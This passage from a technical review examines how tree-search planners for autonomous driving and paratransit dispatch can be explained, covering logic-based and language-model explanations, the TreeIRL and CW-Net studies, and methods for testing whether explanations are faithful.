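where $t_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated drop-off time, $t_d$ is the time the passenger requested and $t_a$ is the permitted delay. The checker goes through the tree, flags every node that breaks the condition and records by how many minutes. Another template turns the results into text. In one example, the passenger wants to arrive by 5:33 pm and the planner has simulated about 150 futures. The answer is that the vehicle misses this time in about 10% of cases, by 19 to 27 minutes and 23 on average, mainly because it makes about four other stops first.

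In strict logic, the answer to this question is just "false", so the useful details come from ordinary counting. All but one of the formulas An and colleagues list are AG formulas with a simple condition, and checking one only requires looking for a node that breaks the condition. The exception is an AF formula, which requires that the passenger eventually be dropped off on every path. It fails if the search stopped exploring any branch before the drop-off, even if the vehicle was on its way there.

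The percentage depends on what is counted. In the small driving tree, one of six nodes, one of five simulations and one of three paths break the two-second rule, which gives 17%, 20% or 33%. An and colleagues calculate their percentage from the expanded nodes, but the dispatcher reads it as how often the vehicle will be late. The search expands promising branches more than others, so the share of nodes isn't the probability that the vehicle will be late.

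Choosing the wrong formula can reverse an answer. In their introduction, An and colleagues translate the question about a late drop-off as $AG(t_{\text{est}} > t_{\text{allowed}})$, which requires the passenger to be late on every path. The formula in their table instead requires the passenger to be on time on every path. If the passenger is late on 10% of paths, both formulas are false, but the first result suggests the answer "no, not late" and the second suggests "yes, possibly late". The negation of the table's formula is $EF(\text{late})$, which means the passenger is late at some point on at least one path.

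For a contrastive question, the program first checks for broken constraints, since a vehicle can be rejected just for being full. If it finds none, it compares efficiency. One sample answer lists scores of 192 for the recommended vehicle and 35 for the alternative, and a service rate more than 400% better for the recommended one. The answer doesn't include how many simulations produced the 35, so it has the same weakness as other raw tree statistics.

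### Growing the tree to answer a question

When the search has barely explored the alternative, the program can extend the tree. It finds the node where the planner would have assigned the request to the other vehicle, makes that node the root of a new tree and runs MCTS from there. It then checks the formulas on the new tree. In a sample answer, the program examined 74 new futures and reported that the alternative still wasn't the best choice. In 84% of those futures, the passenger would arrive about 33 minutes too early.

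This answer may not give the planner's reason. The reward function in the paper adds the requested drop-off time minus the actual one, so if that term has a positive weight, arriving 33 minutes early raises the score and can't explain why the alternative scored lower. The printed function may be a simplification or contain a mistake, but checking formulas wouldn't reveal a mismatch between the answer and the reward, because the formulas test rules that the researchers wrote separately from the reward.

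Extending only one branch also makes the comparison uneven. Averages from small searches tend to be too low, as Coulom found in Go, so another 74 simulations could raise the alternative's score simply by making its search larger. A fairer test would give the recommended action the same number.

An and colleagues also include a template for asking whether the program would change its recommendation if it searched another option further. This question is practical for a dispatcher, who can ask it before the assignment takes effect and then choose the other vehicle, but a passenger usually asks about a lane change when it's too late to change the decision.

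### The survey

To test the explanations, An and colleagues recruited 82 people through a mass email and Slack messages. The participants saw five scenarios: delayed arrivals, early arrivals, violations by alternative plans, additional vehicles and the choice of a more distant vehicle. Each scenario came with the planner's recommendation and three explanations: a map of the vehicles and passengers that marked any broken rules; a picture of the search tree with its states, actions and scores; and the generated text.

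Participants rated how well they understood each explanation, how satisfying and complete it was, and how much it helped them judge the planner's reliability, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The text had the highest average on all four measures in every scenario. Its advantage was largest for judging reliability, and was larger among people who didn't know MCTS. People found the map easier to understand than the tree. An and colleagues call the text's advantage significant, but they show these ratings only as bar charts and don't name a statistical test.

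The text was also the only explanation in full sentences and the only interactive one, since participants chose questions from a list. Either difference could have raised its ratings even if the logic had no effect. A better comparison would use text that answered the same questions without checking the tree.

Few participants resembled the intended users. About 73% were unfamiliar with paratransit, while 60% knew at least something about MCTS. (The percentages match whole numbers of people out of 67, not 82, so some participants probably skipped the background questions.)

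Participants also rated the three types of question. These are the overall averages in the paper.

| Type of question | Enough detail | Irrelevant details (lower is better) | Tells how accurate the planner is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4.33 | 2.40 | 3.96 |
| Contrastive | 4.28 | 2.50 | 3.98 |
| Tree expansion | 4.35 | 2.64 | 4.08 |

The differences are much smaller than the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 1. They also depend on how the ratings are averaged. An and colleagues write that contrastive answers had the most sufficient detail, but these answers come last in the overall figures. If we average the paper's ratings for the five scenarios, contrastive answers come first at 4.37, followed by factual answers at 4.23 and tree expansion at 4.18.

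The questions people chose to ask may be more informative. People mostly picked factual questions in the first three scenarios, but they picked contrastive ones much more often in the last two, which had more vehicles. Passengers in traffic could do the same, since they have more reason to ask "why not?" when the vehicle had several plausible options.

### What driving would require

To use this method in a car, designers would have to replace seats and drop-off times with gaps, lanes and speed limits, which is fairly easy. They would also have to change the tree. IGP2 uses the same node for Change-left whatever the other cars do, so the gap there might be 1.8 seconds in one simulation and 3.5 in another. The planner would have to save the traffic from each simulation for the checker to read. It would also have to record the smallest gap during each macro action, since a gap can shrink and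 recover between nodes.

If the tree had a separate branch for each way the traffic might develop, its paths would mix the vehicle's choices with those of other drivers. $AG(\text{gap} \ge 2)$ would then be too strict, because it fails if the vehicle could create a small gap through its own bad choice. $EG(\text{gap} \ge 2)$, which requires one path with a safe gap throughout, would be too lenient, because that path might depend on another driver happening to make room. A passenger wants to know whether the vehicle had an option that was safe whatever the others did. For one step, this is

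$$EX\,AX(\text{gap} \ge 2)$$

provided that the tree puts the vehicle's action and the traffic's response on alternate levels. The formula means that there is an action after which the gap is large enough for every sampled response. Each further step requires another pair of operators inside the formula.

The formulas would also have to test factors that affect the planner's decisions. None of the reward components described for IGP2 measures the gap to the car ahead. Suppose IGP2 rejected a lane change because it was slow, and the gap also fell below two seconds in half the simulations. "The gap would have been too small" would then be a false explanation of the decision, even though it accurately described those simulations. Designers could avoid this by checking only the reward components and constraints that the planner applies.

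### A language model writes the formula

Templates limit people to the questions researchers thought of. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, lets dispatchers type anything and uses a language model to turn it into logic.

The model first decides whether the question is about a particular decision or about the service and the algorithm in general. For general questions, the program retrieves the most relevant of 34 pieces from a knowledge base of about 3,000 words. Each question about a decision is assigned to one of 26 types. Each type has a prompt with example questions and their translations into logic, which the model uses to translate the new question.

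Ordinary code then computes the evidence at one of three levels. *Base-level* evidence comes from a single node, such as how many passengers a vehicle would have on board. *Derived* evidence combines several nodes, such as an average delay. *Logic comparison* evidence uses CTL to compare two branches. Finally, a language model receives the question and the results and writes the answer.

An and colleagues wrote 620 test questions, each with a reference answer, and ran each three times. They scored the answers with BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to the reference, and FactCC, a classifier trained to predict whether a text is factually consistent with a source. They report results "@1" and "@3", which presumably mean one attempt and the best of three.

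| Method | FactCC, @1 | FactCC, @3 | BERTScore, @1 | BERTScore, @3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 25.8% | 34.6% | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 with logic | 67.9% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 42.3% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o with logic | 72.1% | 81.3% | 88.5% | 94.8% |

The improvements are large, but a dispatcher would normally get one answer, and about three in ten first answers fail the factual check even with the logic. The paper emphasises the @3 results when describing the improvement. It also doesn't report how much of the search tree the language models had when working alone, and a model without the tree could only guess. The BERTScore comparison may favour the full system because the people who built it also wrote the reference answers.

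All 16 percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 520, not 620. With 26 types of question, that would be 20 per type, so the table probably leaves out 100 general questions. The researchers prepared the correct type and logic for every question but don't report how often the model chose them, so readers can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the translation or from the final text.

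A fuller version of the system, *LogiEx* (2026), can run a new search under conditions the user specifies. For example, a dispatcher could ask whether the same vehicle would still be the best choice in congestion. Tree expansion looks further into an option under the original conditions, while a new search changes the conditions, much as AXIS does in a driving simulator. The researchers report that practitioners in a user study preferred this form of explanation to the others. The reported improvements over plain language models, up to 7.9 times on BERTScore and 1.6 times on FactCC, match figures from the 2025 paper.

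### A language model reads the tree

The logic requires experts to write new variables, example translations and scoring code for each application. In May 2026, Lu and colleagues removed the logic and had a language model, Llama 3.3, explain the recorded search directly.

The model first extracts the question's type, the state and action it concerns and, where relevant, the path. A rule-based check, with a person involved, then determines whether the tree has enough evidence. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node. The model then receives the visit counts, values and risk figures for that part of the tree and writes an explanation.

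Lu and colleagues tested this on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent often slides in a direction it didn't choose. They wrote 21 questions and checked each stage by hand.

| Stage | Correct |
|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 |
| State | 20 of 21 |
| Action | 15 of 21 |
| Path | 19 of 21 |
| Whether the tree has enough evidence | 21 of 21 |

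The perfect score was for the rules, not the language model. The model did worst at identifying the action, which matters a great deal for contrastive questions. If a passenger asks why the car didn't brake and the model looks up the lane change, the answer can be wrong even if every number in it is accurate. Lu and colleagues didn't test the extra simulations separately.

They also checked whether the explanations mentioned the agent's choice, the risk and the action in the question. According to their table, 15 of 21 passed every check. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%. Some of the counts differ between the table and the text. For example, the table has 16 explanations that mention the agent's choice, and the text has 15.

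An explanation can pass these checks and still be wrong, as the paper's example shows. The model was asked why the agent moved left, and its answer was that left had the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. This is a good answer for a planner that chooses by value. But the explanation also includes the claim that the agent rejected moving down because of its high risk, which is listed as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. The risk of moving left was 58.4%, so if the first figure were right, moving down would have been much safer. The explanation also leaves out one of the four possible moves without a reason.

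Even if the figures were consistent, the reference to risk would need support. In a standard search, danger affects the choice only by lowering the average reward, so a separate risk figure can be accurate even if it did not determine the choice. A newer model than Llama 3.3 would probably copy the numbers correctly, but it would still need information about how the planner makes its final choice.

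### Where errors can enter

The three systems give the language model progressively more of the work.

| | An and colleagues, 2024 | An and colleagues, 2025 | Lu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interprets the question | Template | Language model | Language model |
| Evaluates the evidence | Code | Code | Language model, from recorded statistics |
| Writes the answer | Template | Language model | Language model |
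| Experts must write | Templates, variables and formulas | 26 question types with examples, variables, scoring code and background text | Prompts, question categories and rules for when to search further |
| Guaranteed if the code is correct | The result is right for the formula and the recorded tree, and the text reports it | The result is right for the formula, but the formula may not fit the question and the text may not match the result | The recorded statistics are available to the model |

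Lu and colleagues' approach, which they call template-free, still sorts questions into fixed categories. It saves the work of writing formulas and scoring code for each new application, which would be considerable for driving, but nothing checks whether the model interprets the numbers correctly. The 2024 system has the opposite problem, because it gives no answer when a dispatcher's question fits no template.

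In the 2025 system, a mistranslation is harder to notice than a wrong number. Suppose a passenger asks, "Was it safe to stay in our lane?" and the model writes $EF(\text{gap} \ge 2)$ instead of $AG(\text{gap} \ge 2)$. The code would correctly report that the formula holds, because the gap was large enough at the start. The passenger would then hear "yes" even if every simulation of staying in the lane ended in a crash.

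A driving system could reduce this risk by using a language model only to interpret the question. Code would then check the tree, and a template would word the answer. The template could also include the test, as in "In all 11 simulated drives where we stayed in our lane, the gap stayed above two seconds." An engineer could then see which formula the code had checked, and a passenger would at least know that the claim was based on 11 simulated drives.

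## Planners in which neural networks share the decision

A search tree can explain a decision only if it contains the reasons for that decision. IGP2's tree contains most of them, and the rest come from goal recognition, whose steps an engineer can follow. Other driving planners use neural networks for some of this work, and a network's reasons are spread over a large number of learned weights. Networks can take over four jobs in a planner, and each leaves a different question unanswered.

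| The network's job | What the tree still contains | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing actions | How often the search tried each action | Why did the search hardly try braking? |
| Predicting traffic | The predicted movements | Why did the planner expect that car to pull out? |
| Estimating values | A number at the end of each branch | What was likely to happen after that point? |
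| Making the final choice | The options and their rewards | Why this option, when another had a higher reward? |

### Proposing actions and predicting traffic

An early planner of this kind, MBAPPE, uses a network for the first two jobs. Chekroun, Gilles and colleagues (2023) presented its search as inherently explainable. The planner chooses between 169 combinations of acceleration and steering angle. Before each search, a network predicts where the ego vehicle and every nearby vehicle will go. The forecasts for the other vehicles become the traffic in the simulations. The forecast for the ego vehicle becomes a prior. This prior and a hand-written one, which favours going straight at a constant speed, guide the first second of each simulated drive.

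The rewards are easy to read. A path loses 5 points for hitting a car or a pedestrian, 2 for hitting an object, 1 for leaving the drivable area and half a point for leaving the route. Chekroun and colleagues didn't use a network to estimate values, because the search can check directly whether the vehicle crashes or leaves the road in the next six to eight seconds. The search also makes the final choice, so the tree shows why the planner preferred one path to another, given the forecasts. As with IGP2, the tree doesn't show the reasons for the forecasts, but here those reasons are inside a neural network.

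Chekroun and colleagues tested four versions on 1,118 nuPlan scenes, with 256 simulations per decision, and found that the priors mattered a great deal.

| Prior | Scenes with a collision | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 26 |
| Network only | 11% | 65 |
| Hand-written only | 6% | 82 |
| Both | 5% | 86 |

All four versions used the same rewards and traffic forecasts, so the difference comes from which actions the search tried. Both priors favour some actions only slightly, yet the hand-written one raised the score by 56 points, and the network added four more. An explanation based only on rewards would omit this influence. However, most of the benefit came from the hand-written prior, which an engineer can describe in a sentence.

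With a stronger prediction network, MBAPPE scored 90, compared with 84 for that network's own planner. The stronger network changed both the forecasts and the prior, so the result doesn't show which helped. A planner that combined a car-following formula with a small network, without tree search, scored 93.

Peridis and colleagues studied the first job by itself, in simulated traffic without lanes, where automated vehicles can use the full width of the road. They ran their planner with 1,000 simulations per decision and trained a network to predict which action it would choose. The network agreed with the search only 72% of the time, partly because the search has a random element and can choose differently in identical situations. They then added the network's advice to the UCB1 score as an extra term,

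$$C\,\frac{P}{n+1}$$

where $P$ is the probability the network gives the action, $n$ is the action's visit count and $C$ sets the weight of the advice. With $C = 1$ and $P = 0.5$, the term is 0.5 before the first visit, 0.05 after nine visits and 0.005 after 99. The network therefore has most of its influence early on, and a long search can overrule it.

In the lightest traffic, the guided search avoided all collisions with 100 simulations per decision, while the unguided one needed 500. In heavier traffic, the guided search needed more simulations but still reached zero collisions first. With only 30 or 50 simulations, however, it did slightly worse than the unguided search. Peridis and colleagues suggest that such short searches stop before they can correct the network's bias. The same could happen in a planner like IGP2, which runs 30 simulations. Comparing the searches by number of simulations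 also leaves out the time needed to run the network, and the researchers say their mixed Python and C++ software doesn't yet give representative speeds.

As with PUCT, a low visit count can reflect either poor results or a low prior from the network. Storing the prior beside the visit count takes almost no extra memory and would help an engineer tell the two apart. It wouldn't explain the prior itself, which comes from patterns in thousands of earlier decisions.

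### Estimating values

TreeIRL, from the self-driving car company Motional, shows what can go wrong when a network estimates values. The planner controls only the speed of the car, which follows the centre of its lane. Before settling on a design, Tomov and colleagues trained a network by trial and error in simulated traffic and tried using it in the search to supply the prior, to choose the actions in the rollouts, or to replace the rollouts with an estimate of their value.

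In each of these roles, the network tended to make the car more cautious, with fewer collisions but less progress. Tomov and colleagues think this is because the network's input covers only the ego vehicle and the vehicle directly ahead, so it has no information about a car in the next lane until that car has moved in front. During training, cars therefore cut in without warning, and the network probably learned to keep back all the time.

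Suppose a search with this network rejects accelerating because the estimated value at the end of that branch is low. An explanation program could correctly report that accelerating scored badly, but the reason for the low score might be the risk of a car cutting in, even if the next lane is empty. The tree would contain no such car, because the estimate replaced the part of the simulation in which one could have appeared.

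Using the network for the prior, the rollouts and the completion of the final trajectories was also too slow. It took 912 milliseconds per decision, and Tomov and colleagues needed a decision in less than 100. The version they chose takes 10 milliseconds and has no network inside the search. It starts with equal priors for all actions, and its rollouts use the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. TreeIRL still uses one network to predict the traffic before the search begins and another to make the final choice after it ends.

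### How TreeIRL chooses a trajectory

The search chooses among five levels of jerk, from −2 to 2 metres per second cubed, every half-second for eight seconds. This gives about 153 billion possible sequences, of which the search simulates 400. The reward penalises collisions, jerk, strong acceleration, departures from the speed limit and getting within two metres of the vehicle ahead. All 400 simulations use the same traffic forecast, to which the prediction network assigns the highest probability, and the other vehicles don't react to the ego vehicle.

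After the search, TreeIRL collects 100 candidate trajectories instead of returning the best action, as an ordinary search would. It goes through the tree, taking the most-visited branches first, until it has reached 100 end points, and uses the IDM to extend each path to the full eight seconds. Most of the candidates should suit the situation, because the search runs most of its simulations on promising branches.

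The second stage is a network called the scorer. Tomov and colleagues trained it on 1,360 hours of expert human driving by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what people value from how they behave. For each recorded situation, they found the candidate closest to what the human driver did, leaving out candidates that would have hit another vehicle. The scorer gives each candidate $i$ a score $z_i$, and training raises the probability of the human-like candidate,

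$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{e^{z^*}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

where $\tau^*$ is that candidate and $z^*$ is its score. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidates, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training puts more weight on the first moments of each trajectory, since later human actions often respond to events that nobody could have predicted, such as a light turning green. On the road, TreeIRL simply takes the candidate with the highest score.

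The published procedure doesn't remove unsafe candidates, although Tomov and colleagues describe the candidates as safe. It collects every end point in a popular branch before moving to the next branch. A popular branch can contain poor continuations that the search tried only once, and the scorer has to reject those.

### How TreeIRL drove

Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with a version that uses the same search but has no scorer and follows the first candidate on the list. They also tested DriveIRL, an older Motional planner that has a similar scorer but generates candidates by a fixed procedure, and DriveIRL-Safe, which adds a filter to remove trajectories likely to end in a collision. The table gives averages per simulated scene.

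| Test | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, 7,051 scenes: at-fault collisions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| nuPlan: progress compared with a human driver | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Difficult cut-ins, 134 scenes: at-fault collisions | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Difficult cut-ins: comfort | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Detailed simulator, 717 scenes: front collisions | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
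| Detailed simulator: excessive jerk | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Detailed simulator: excessive acceleration or braking | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The planners hardly differ in ordinary traffic. In the difficult cut-ins, where another car suddenly appears a short distance ahead, adding the scorer to the search removed about two fifths of the collisions. The scorer's effect on comfort was mixed in the detailed simulator, where it reduced excessive jerk but slightly increased excessive acceleration. Tomov and colleagues suggest thinking of the search as providing safety and the scorer as providing comfort, though they note that the scorer improves safety too. An explanation program therefore can't assume that the tree contains all the safety reasons for a decision.

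The four planners then drove a total of 536 miles on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver ready to take over. TreeIRL drove half of those miles. The takeover counts below are calculated from the paper's mileages and rates.

| | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
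| Miles per takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per uncomfortable event, as judged on board | 1.40 | 1.74 | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Miles per mild case of uncomfortable braking, as detected by software | 7.2 | 64.3 | 17.6 | 15.8 |

TreeIRL went more than twice as far between takeovers as any other planner. Its comparison with the search alone is the most informative, because both used the same trajectory-smoothing program, while the DriveIRL planners used a different one. The search alone needed takeovers 2.3 times as often as TreeIRL, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 4.7 if takeovers are treated as independent events. The scorer probably helped, but how much is very uncertain.

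Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as about two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL. That figure fits takeovers in which the safety driver had to prevent a collision with the car ahead, which happened 25 times with DriveIRL and never with TreeIRL. But takeovers of all kinds were only about 12 times rarer with TreeIRL. Tomov and colleagues also report that TreeIRL did better on every on-road measure, which the last row of the table contradicts.

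TreeIRL drove 268 miles without a takeover caused by a car ahead or a car cutting in, but a true rate of one such takeover every 90 miles would still be plausible over that distance. Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement. Tomov and colleagues reran the takeover situations in simulation and found that a substantial number would not have led to a collision. They still consider takeovers a good measure of how safe a passenger would feel.

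### What TreeIRL's tree could explain

Suppose the prediction network forecasts that a car will cut in, and TreeIRL brakes gently. These are three of the 100 candidates, with invented numbers.

| Candidate | Reward in the search | Score from the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Brake firmly | −2.8 | 1.0 |
| Hold speed | −9.0 | 0.0 |

A passenger might ask why the car slowed down instead of holding its speed. In the tree's simulations, holding speed led to a collision with the car that was about to cut in, and braking didn't. But the scorer receives only the traffic scene and the candidate trajectories, without the search's rewards or visit counts. The simulated collision therefore can't have been the reason for the low score it gave to holding speed, although the scorer may have detected the same danger from the scene. "Holding speed would have caused a collision" accurately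 describes the simulations, but it is only probably the correct explanation for the choice.

If holding speed isn't on the list, the tree better explains why the planner didn't choose it. The search made that decision by running its simulations on other options, and because the priors are equal, the rewards explain why. An explanation program should therefore first check whether the alternative was among the 100 candidates.

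The passenger might instead ask, "Why did you brake gently and not firmly?" The tree would mislead here, because firm braking has the higher reward. XAVI and CEMA both look for reward components that changed with the chosen action, so they might find that gentle braking had less jerk and produce the explanation "to make the ride smoother". But the search had already counted jerk, and firm braking still had the higher reward. The choice depended on the scorer, and the only reason available from it is that gentle braking looked more like human driving, which is the reason for every decision TreeIRL makes and so doesn't explain this one.

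Sometimes the scorer has little influence on what the car does next. If one first action attracts 250 of the 400 simulations, its branch could easily contain 100 end points, and every candidate would begin with the same half-second of driving. TreeIRL replans about ten times a second, so the search would in effect have determined the car's next move. The relative influence of the search and the scorer can change from moment to moment, and a program could track it by counting the different first actions on the list.

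XAVI also couldn't identify which car mattered, because it can't rank vehicles that have only one predicted behaviour, and TreeIRL uses a single forecast for each vehicle. Repeating the decision with one car removed would work much better than in IGP2, because TreeIRL's search doesn't sample traffic at random and uses random numbers only to break near-ties. A search takes about 10 milliseconds, so testing every nearby car would be quick. As long as the scorer is also rerun, this test covers the whole planner, including the networks. It would show that the car in the next lane made TreeIRL brake, but not why the prediction network expected that car to cut in.

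The reason for a car's behavior can also lie outside the planner. When Tomov and colleagues connected their search to a slower program for smoothing trajectories, uncomfortable braking became more frequent. They suspect that the search planned gentle braking several times in a row, each time as if the car had already carried out the previous command, and that the planned braking had become harsh by the time the slower program caught up. If so, each search tree would contain only a small change in braking, and explaining the jolt to a passenger would require describing the delay between the two programs.

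### Making a network decide through named concepts

Another approach is to change the network so that it uses named concepts to make decisions. Researchers at MIT and Motional did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), described in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they inserted CW-Net into the middle of an existing learned planner. It turns the planner's internal summary of the scene into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", which the last part of the planner has to use when deciding what to do.

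The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that the extra layer wouldn't make the car drive worse. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%.

The concepts CW-Net displays also feed into its decision, unlike the explanations from a post-hoc explainer such as XAVI. The researchers call this "causally faithful". The claim applies to the modified planner. The original planner might choose the same trajectory for different reasons, so the concepts would not necessarily explain the decisions of a car that still used it.

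An explanation can also be faithful to the planner but wrong about the road. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. CW-Net's display attributed the stops to "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped again. The explanation was useful because it accurately reported the planner's mistake.

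Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* describes a similar test near a passenger pick-up zone, where the car stopped repeatedly and the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver changed the car's position relative to the parked vehicles, the activation of that concept fell and the car drove on. This is stronger evidence than the display alone, because the car's behaviour changed along with the concept's activation.

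### The cyclist the planner left out

In the most serious test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that it was stopping for the cyclist, but the "close to cyclist" concept was barely active. The driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency system had braked each time.

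MIT News attributes the fault to a model that wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on this. Drawing on the paper, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists.

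CW-Net didn't explain why the car stopped, because the emergency system was outside the planner and no concept represented it. The low activation only showed that the driver's explanation was probably wrong, and the researchers had to investigate further to find the right one. A search tree could have provided similar evidence. If a tree-search planner had no information about the cyclist, its tree would contain an empty road and a plan to drive on, and an engineer could see that this plan didn't match the car's stop.

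### Whether the concepts helped people

The researchers also ran online studies in which people predicted what the car would do. According to The Rundown, one study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, with 99 people who passed attention checks, compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. The concepts improved people's predictions, including, in the larger study, predictions of surprising events.

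Prediction is a better test than user ratings, but the results don't show that a safety driver could use the concepts in time to prevent a crash. The larger study used recordings of manual driving on public roads. The Rundown reports that the project's page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, which the researchers tested with few scenarios and one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, which is a serious drawback when they should be watching the road.

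Neither MIT's nor Motional's account mentions tree search. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version of Motional's deep-learning system, so CW-Net's results are evidence about explaining a learned planner, not a search. But the concepts feed a stage that scores possible trajectories, and TreeIRL also has such a stage. Adding a concept layer to TreeIRL's scorer would help explain the part of the decision that can't be explained from its tree.

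Concepts like "close to cyclist" describe the scene, which is the same for every candidate, so a list of active concepts would not fully answer a contrastive question such as why gentle braking beat firm braking. An engineer could switch off one concept at a time and score the candidates again. If firm braking won with "approaching stopped vehicle" off, that concept would be part of the reason for braking gently. With 100 candidates and a few dozen concepts, this would take a few thousand extra scores per question and no new simulations.

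## Whether the explanations are faithful and useful

Switching off a concept and scoring the candidates again directly tests whether that concept affected the planner's choice. Most explanations of tree search have not been tested this strictly. Researchers usually ask whether an explanation is "correct", which can mean that it matches the search, that the search matches what the vehicle then did, or that the simulated futures match what happens on the road.

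### A faithful report of a wrong prediction

Suppose a car brakes because a child is about to step out from behind a parked van. The ego vehicle behind it hasn't detected the child. Its planner gives a probability of 0.86 to the car turning right at the junction, so the ego vehicle moves to the left lane to save time. The passenger hears, "I changed lanes because the car ahead is probably turning off." This explanation matches the search, and the vehicle carried out the plan the search chose. But the car wasn't turning off, and none of the simulated futures included a child.

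The explanation is very useful to an engineer because it leads to the faulty prediction. But it also gives the passenger a calm, sensible reason for the car's decision when they should be worried.

The vehicle's behaviour can also differ from what the search chose. In the CW-Net trials, a separate emergency system stopped the car for a cyclist, so even a perfect explanation of the planner's decision would not have accounted for the stop. Engineers can detect such cases by logging which program issued the final command and comparing the planned path with the driven one.

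Engineers need data from many drives to check whether the planner's simulated futures match what happens on the road. In cases where the planner gives another driver's turn a probability of about 0.86, the driver should turn about 86% of the time. Engineers can check this without any explanations of the planner's decisions.

The evaluations of XAVI, CEMA and AXIS don't clearly separate faithfulness from usefulness because they compare each explanation with an expert's account of the scene. That account combines what happened on the road with the expert's interpretation of the planner. A program could match it just by describing the traffic sensibly, as ChatGPT did in two of CEMA's four scenes without access to the planner.

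### Testing an explanation against the planner

Engineers can test explanations more strictly if they can rerun the planner in a simulator. The most direct test is to remove the cause given in the explanation and plan again. For example, if the explanation for a lane change is that another car braked, the engineer makes that car hold its speed, changes nothing else, and checks whether the ego vehicle still changes lanes.

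The search uses random numbers, so one pair of searches isn't enough to test an explanation. Suppose the planner changes lanes in 27 of 30 searches when the car brakes and in 6 of 30 when it doesn't. The braking raises the rate by 70 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52 to 88. At those rates, a single pair of searches would show the expected switch only 72% of the time. The engineer should also alter a car that the explanation doesn't mention. If that changes the decision just as much, the explanation is missing something important.

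An explanation that gives the other car's turn as the reason for changing lanes at all would probably fail this test, because the planners that didn't predict the turn also changed lanes.

To test a stated purpose, such as "to get there sooner", the engineer changes the reward instead of the traffic. In the invented lane-change example, staying takes 30 seconds, while changing takes 24 seconds and incurs a two-point penalty for angular acceleration. Changing lanes scores higher as long as the penalty for each second is more than a third of a point. If the engineer lowers the time penalty below that and the planner stays in its lane, the explanation passes the test. If the planner still changes lanes with no time penalty, some other reward component was enough by itself to make it do so.

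Rerunning the search on the same scene with new random seeds shows how close the decision was and tests the explainer. If almost all the searches choose a lane change but the explanation keeps changing, the explainer is picking up noise.

An engineer can deliberately add a fault to the planner and check whether the explanations reveal it. They could, for example, multiply the weight on travel time by ten or hide one car from the planner. Because the engineer knows what the fault is, they know what the explanations should reveal. "To get there sooner" would not reveal the increased weight, because a planner without the fault gives the same explanation. An explanation can pass the other tests and still be too vague to pass this one.

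The easiest way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to compare every number and ranking in it with the planner's log. This detects false statements but misses true statements about things that didn't affect the decision.

The table shows how far the published evaluations of five methods go.

| Method | Change the named cause and plan again | Change the random numbers | Plant a fault in the planner | Compare with logged values |
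|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAVI | Suggested, not run | Ten runs, but with new starting positions too | Not reported | Not reported |
| CEMA | Not reported | Explainer's worlds resampled, decision not repeated | Not reported | Not reported |
| AXIS | Used to build explanations, one run per query | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| CTL with templates | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Built in, for the recorded tree |
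| Language model reading the tree | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Published example contradicts itself |

Gyevnar and colleagues drew 50 sets of worlds at each sample size and found that the causes CEMA identified stayed much the same. If all the sets came from the same 100 worlds, the larger ones overlap heavily and would agree under almost any method. In one sample conversation, CEMA is asked what would have happened if the third vehicle had gone straight, and it answers, "We would slow down and give way." This would be easy to test by running IGP2 with that vehicle going straight.

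AXIS comes closest to the removal test, but nobody checked its final explanations against new runs. Its test scenes involve irrational drivers and hidden vehicles, so the problems come from the traffic rather than the planner. The most serious gap seems to be that nobody has planted a fault in the planner and tested whether the explanations reveal it, since engineers would want explanations mainly to find faults. This test would also be fairly easy to run, because CEMA's code is public.

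### What people like to hear

An explanation could pass all these tests and still be useless to a passenger. Gyevnar and colleagues studied which explanations people give and which they like, and presented the work at CHI 2025, a conference on how people interact with computers.

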